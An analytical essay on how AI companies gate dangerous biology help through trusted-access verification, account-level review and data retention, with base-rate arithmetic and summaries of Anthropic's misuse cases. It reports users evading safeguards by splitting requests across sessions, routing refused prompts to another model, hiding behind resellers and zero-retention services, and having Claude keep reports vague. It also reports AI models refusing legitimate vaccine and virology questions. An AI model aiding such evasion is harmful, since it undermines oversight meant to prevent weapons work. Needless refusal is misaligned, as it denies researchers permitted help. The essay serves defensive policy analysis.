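Closing every account in the group is much less accurate but may still save the bank money, because small accounts earn little, monitoring them takes staff time, and one missed case can bring a fine. Regulators call this de-risking, and it often affects money transfer companies, businesses that handle a lot of cash, and charities that send funds to war zones.

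GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that about 80 percent of them had closed accounts over money laundering risk. The estimate is a share of banks in a region that examiners consider risky, so it doesn't show how many customers lost accounts or how many of those customers were innocent.

Customers can do little about a closure. An American bank can generally close an account without giving a reason, and any SAR stays secret. The restaurant owner could complain to a regulator but has no general right to make the bank reconsider. Meanwhile, a real launderer can open an account at another bank, which has to start a new customer file.

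### What trusted access checks and unlocks

In May 2026, a forum user called pell reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 paused the chat when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The user could continue with Sonnet 4, an older model. A filter that checks only the question would treat disease-control researchers the same way as anyone else, though the post is not evidence that Anthropic blocked any.

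Trusted access is meant to solve this problem by moving people into a lower-risk group once the company has checked them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organizations. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public health work and supervised teaching.

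The form also covers how the organization supervises its own people, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. These controls matter because a trustworthy university can still employ someone untrustworthy, and the university's name on an account doesn't show who is using it.

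OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Its models can give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks. OpenAI also continues to monitor these users for abuse.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organizations too, and those that pass can use its most capable models for internal research and development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in an access program it was setting up with the US government for life-science professionals. Other biologists and chemists had to keep using its less capable Opus models for professional work. In September, Anthropic expected to open enrollment to scientists soon.

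Verification can help a company even if some attackers get through. Suppose 100,000 people ask the same virology question, 10 of them are attackers, and a miss is 15,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the cost-ratio rule, the company should block anyone with more than about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being an attacker. Without verification, everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the company blocks them all.

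| | People | Attackers | Chance that one is an attacker | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Verified | 20,000 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | Answer |
| Not verified | 80,000 | 9 | about 1 in 8,900 | Block |

The company can now answer 19,999 honest people, but it also helps one attacker. The other 79,991 honest people still get no answer, although the chance that an unchecked person is an attacker has barely changed. The company blocks them only because it hasn't been able to check them.

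### Who can't get verified

*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, gives some idea of who these people are. A virologist in Taiwan writes that the university has no institutional account, so researchers pay for their own. OpenAI's system blocked a question about whether acidity changes inside virus-infected cells. Another researcher, who works alone, only wanted a finished manuscript proofread. The academic who started the thread worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries that already have less equipment and computing power. These complaints come from people with a reason to be angry, so they can't show how common the problem is among researchers.

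Work on dangerous diseases is often most urgent in poorer countries. When Nigeria's government asked researchers to develop Lassa fever vaccines, a scientist whose lab designs vaccines tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In the post *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, the scientist asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work to prevent disease.

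Companies have good reasons to prefer organizations, which can supervise their staff and have reputations to lose. OpenAI also requires most customers to cover its costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their access, and a student or small laboratory may not be able to promise that.

But there are ways to check individuals. On the OpenAI forum, a doctoral student in immunology suggests a yearly review of transcripts, grants and publications. That would help established researchers more than beginners, who have no publications yet but could have a supervisor vouch for them. Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory for its discounted science plan, and the head can then add the lab's other researchers. The plan doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, but trusted access could use the same method.

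A company can also clear individual projects. Anthropic told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Reviewing projects individually requires staff to understand each one, but it could help a scientist whose institution would not pass a general check.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

A scientist with genuine credentials can still do dangerous work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five investigations into biological research that could support weapons development. The company withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

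| Research | What the classifier did | What Anthropic learned about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | The work was for a military institute, and a platform serving dozens of scientists was evading regional limits |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | The user had hidden their location but worked in a credible institution |
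| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed it | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
| Designing molecules based on venoms | Allowed most of it | The work was part of a state-supported program |
| Redesigning toxins | Allowed most of it | The user told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic banned accounts in these five cases, but in three of them its classifier had let most or all of the work through, so a headline such as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* can mislead. In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier allowed the work by design, because its main purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were designing new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

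Anthropic concluded that it can't safely offer its most advanced biology abilities without trusted access. The cases support part of that conclusion, since the work's purpose wasn't clear from the content alone. But they also show why verification is difficult, because the researchers were working scientists and some would probably pass a check of their profession and employer.

If attackers are more likely than other people to have laboratory jobs, the verified group can be more dangerous than the unverified group. Suppose 4 of the 10 attackers in the earlier example get verified, instead of 1. A verified user then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an attacker, compared with about 1 in 13,300 for an unverified user. At the same cost ratio, the company should block both groups. Checking only credentials would make the company's decisions worse.

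Even an honest applicant may not know a project's real purpose, so a company has to judge the institution and the project as well as the person. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. He told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that the United States must deny access to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those countries are still developing prohibited weapons.

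The cost-ratio rule could justify this, but most of the people excluded would probably be innocent. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rest were dangerous, so we can't calculate a base rate for weapons work from these results, but they show that affiliation with a hostile state is weak evidence about any one project.

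### Seeing a project instead of a message

Account-level review looks at a user's activity across many conversations. It can catch a harmful project even when each request looks harmless, because the evidence may be in how the requests fit together.

One of Anthropic's other September cases involved a Russian procurement manager who used Claude for ordinary office work, requesting prices, writing tender documents and looking up suppliers. The emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organization, while briefings for the manager's boss described how to get around European export controls. A reviewer who saw only the emails would have had little reason to worry. In another case, a group in Yemen split its work on guided weapons across sessions so that no single session revealed its aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

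Suppose a user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working on a weapon, and sends eight requests that are each three times as common in weapons projects as in honest ones. A classifier that scores each request alone never puts the probability above about 3 in 100,000. If the requests are independent evidence, reviewing all eight together multiplies the odds by 3 eight times, a factor of 6,561, which raises the probability to about 6 percent. That is enough for staff to look more closely, but not enough to assume the user is guilty.

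The requests may not be independent. If vaccine projects that include one of them usually include the other seven, all eight together are hardly more suspicious than one. A reviewer has to look for something that doesn't fit the innocent explanation, such as a user who keeps changing the purpose or tries to hide who will receive the work.

Account-level review also assumes that an account belongs to one person. The poxvirus reseller's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, so the account's history mixed unrelated projects, and banning the account stopped all of them. One group in a case involving Russian drone developers had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. To see the whole operation, a company has to connect accounts through information such as payment details and network addresses. A mistaken connection can make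 one user look suspicious because of another's activity.

The review usually comes after the model has helped, so it can't replace a classifier that stops a dangerous answer immediately. Bans also may not last. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans in May, and had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies affected, which can help because no single company sees every request.

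### How much of the conversation to keep

A company can't review conversations it has deleted. The chikungunya platform accessed Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid what the platform's users were doing. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, outside that service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts. After the bans, the platform's users kept accessing Claude through zero-retention partners.

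Anthropic considers data retention necessary for finding this kind of misuse, yet in the same month it temporarily exempted eligible Fable 5.1 customers from it. Companies with trade secrets or patient records have a legitimate need for such privacy. Anthropic plans to offer customer-controlled storage instead. How well that protects against misuse will depend on who can inspect the stored conversations when a customer is the suspect.

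Even the 30-day retention period that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 would be too short to catch a slow project. If a user sends one revealing request every two months, reviewers will never have two of them at once. American banks must keep most of their transaction records for five years. But those records are mainly amounts, dates and names, while a chatbot conversation may contain an unpublished discovery or an account of someone's illness.

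The toxin researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, and Anthropic says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that can help governments prepare for threats. Such disclosures may be valuable when a weapons program is involved, but they also give honest laboratories a reason to worry about who reads their work. Keeping text longer is easier to defend for accounts that already have a serious flag than for all accounts, especially if the company limits which staff can open the text and records each time they do.

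A company could also delete ordinary conversations quickly but keep their risk scores for longer. Reviewers could then notice a pattern over several months without having everyone's text. But nobody can check a score once the conversation behind it is gone. A virologist with twenty old flags couldn't show that they all came from the same vaccine project, so the company shouldn't ban anyone based on old scores alone.
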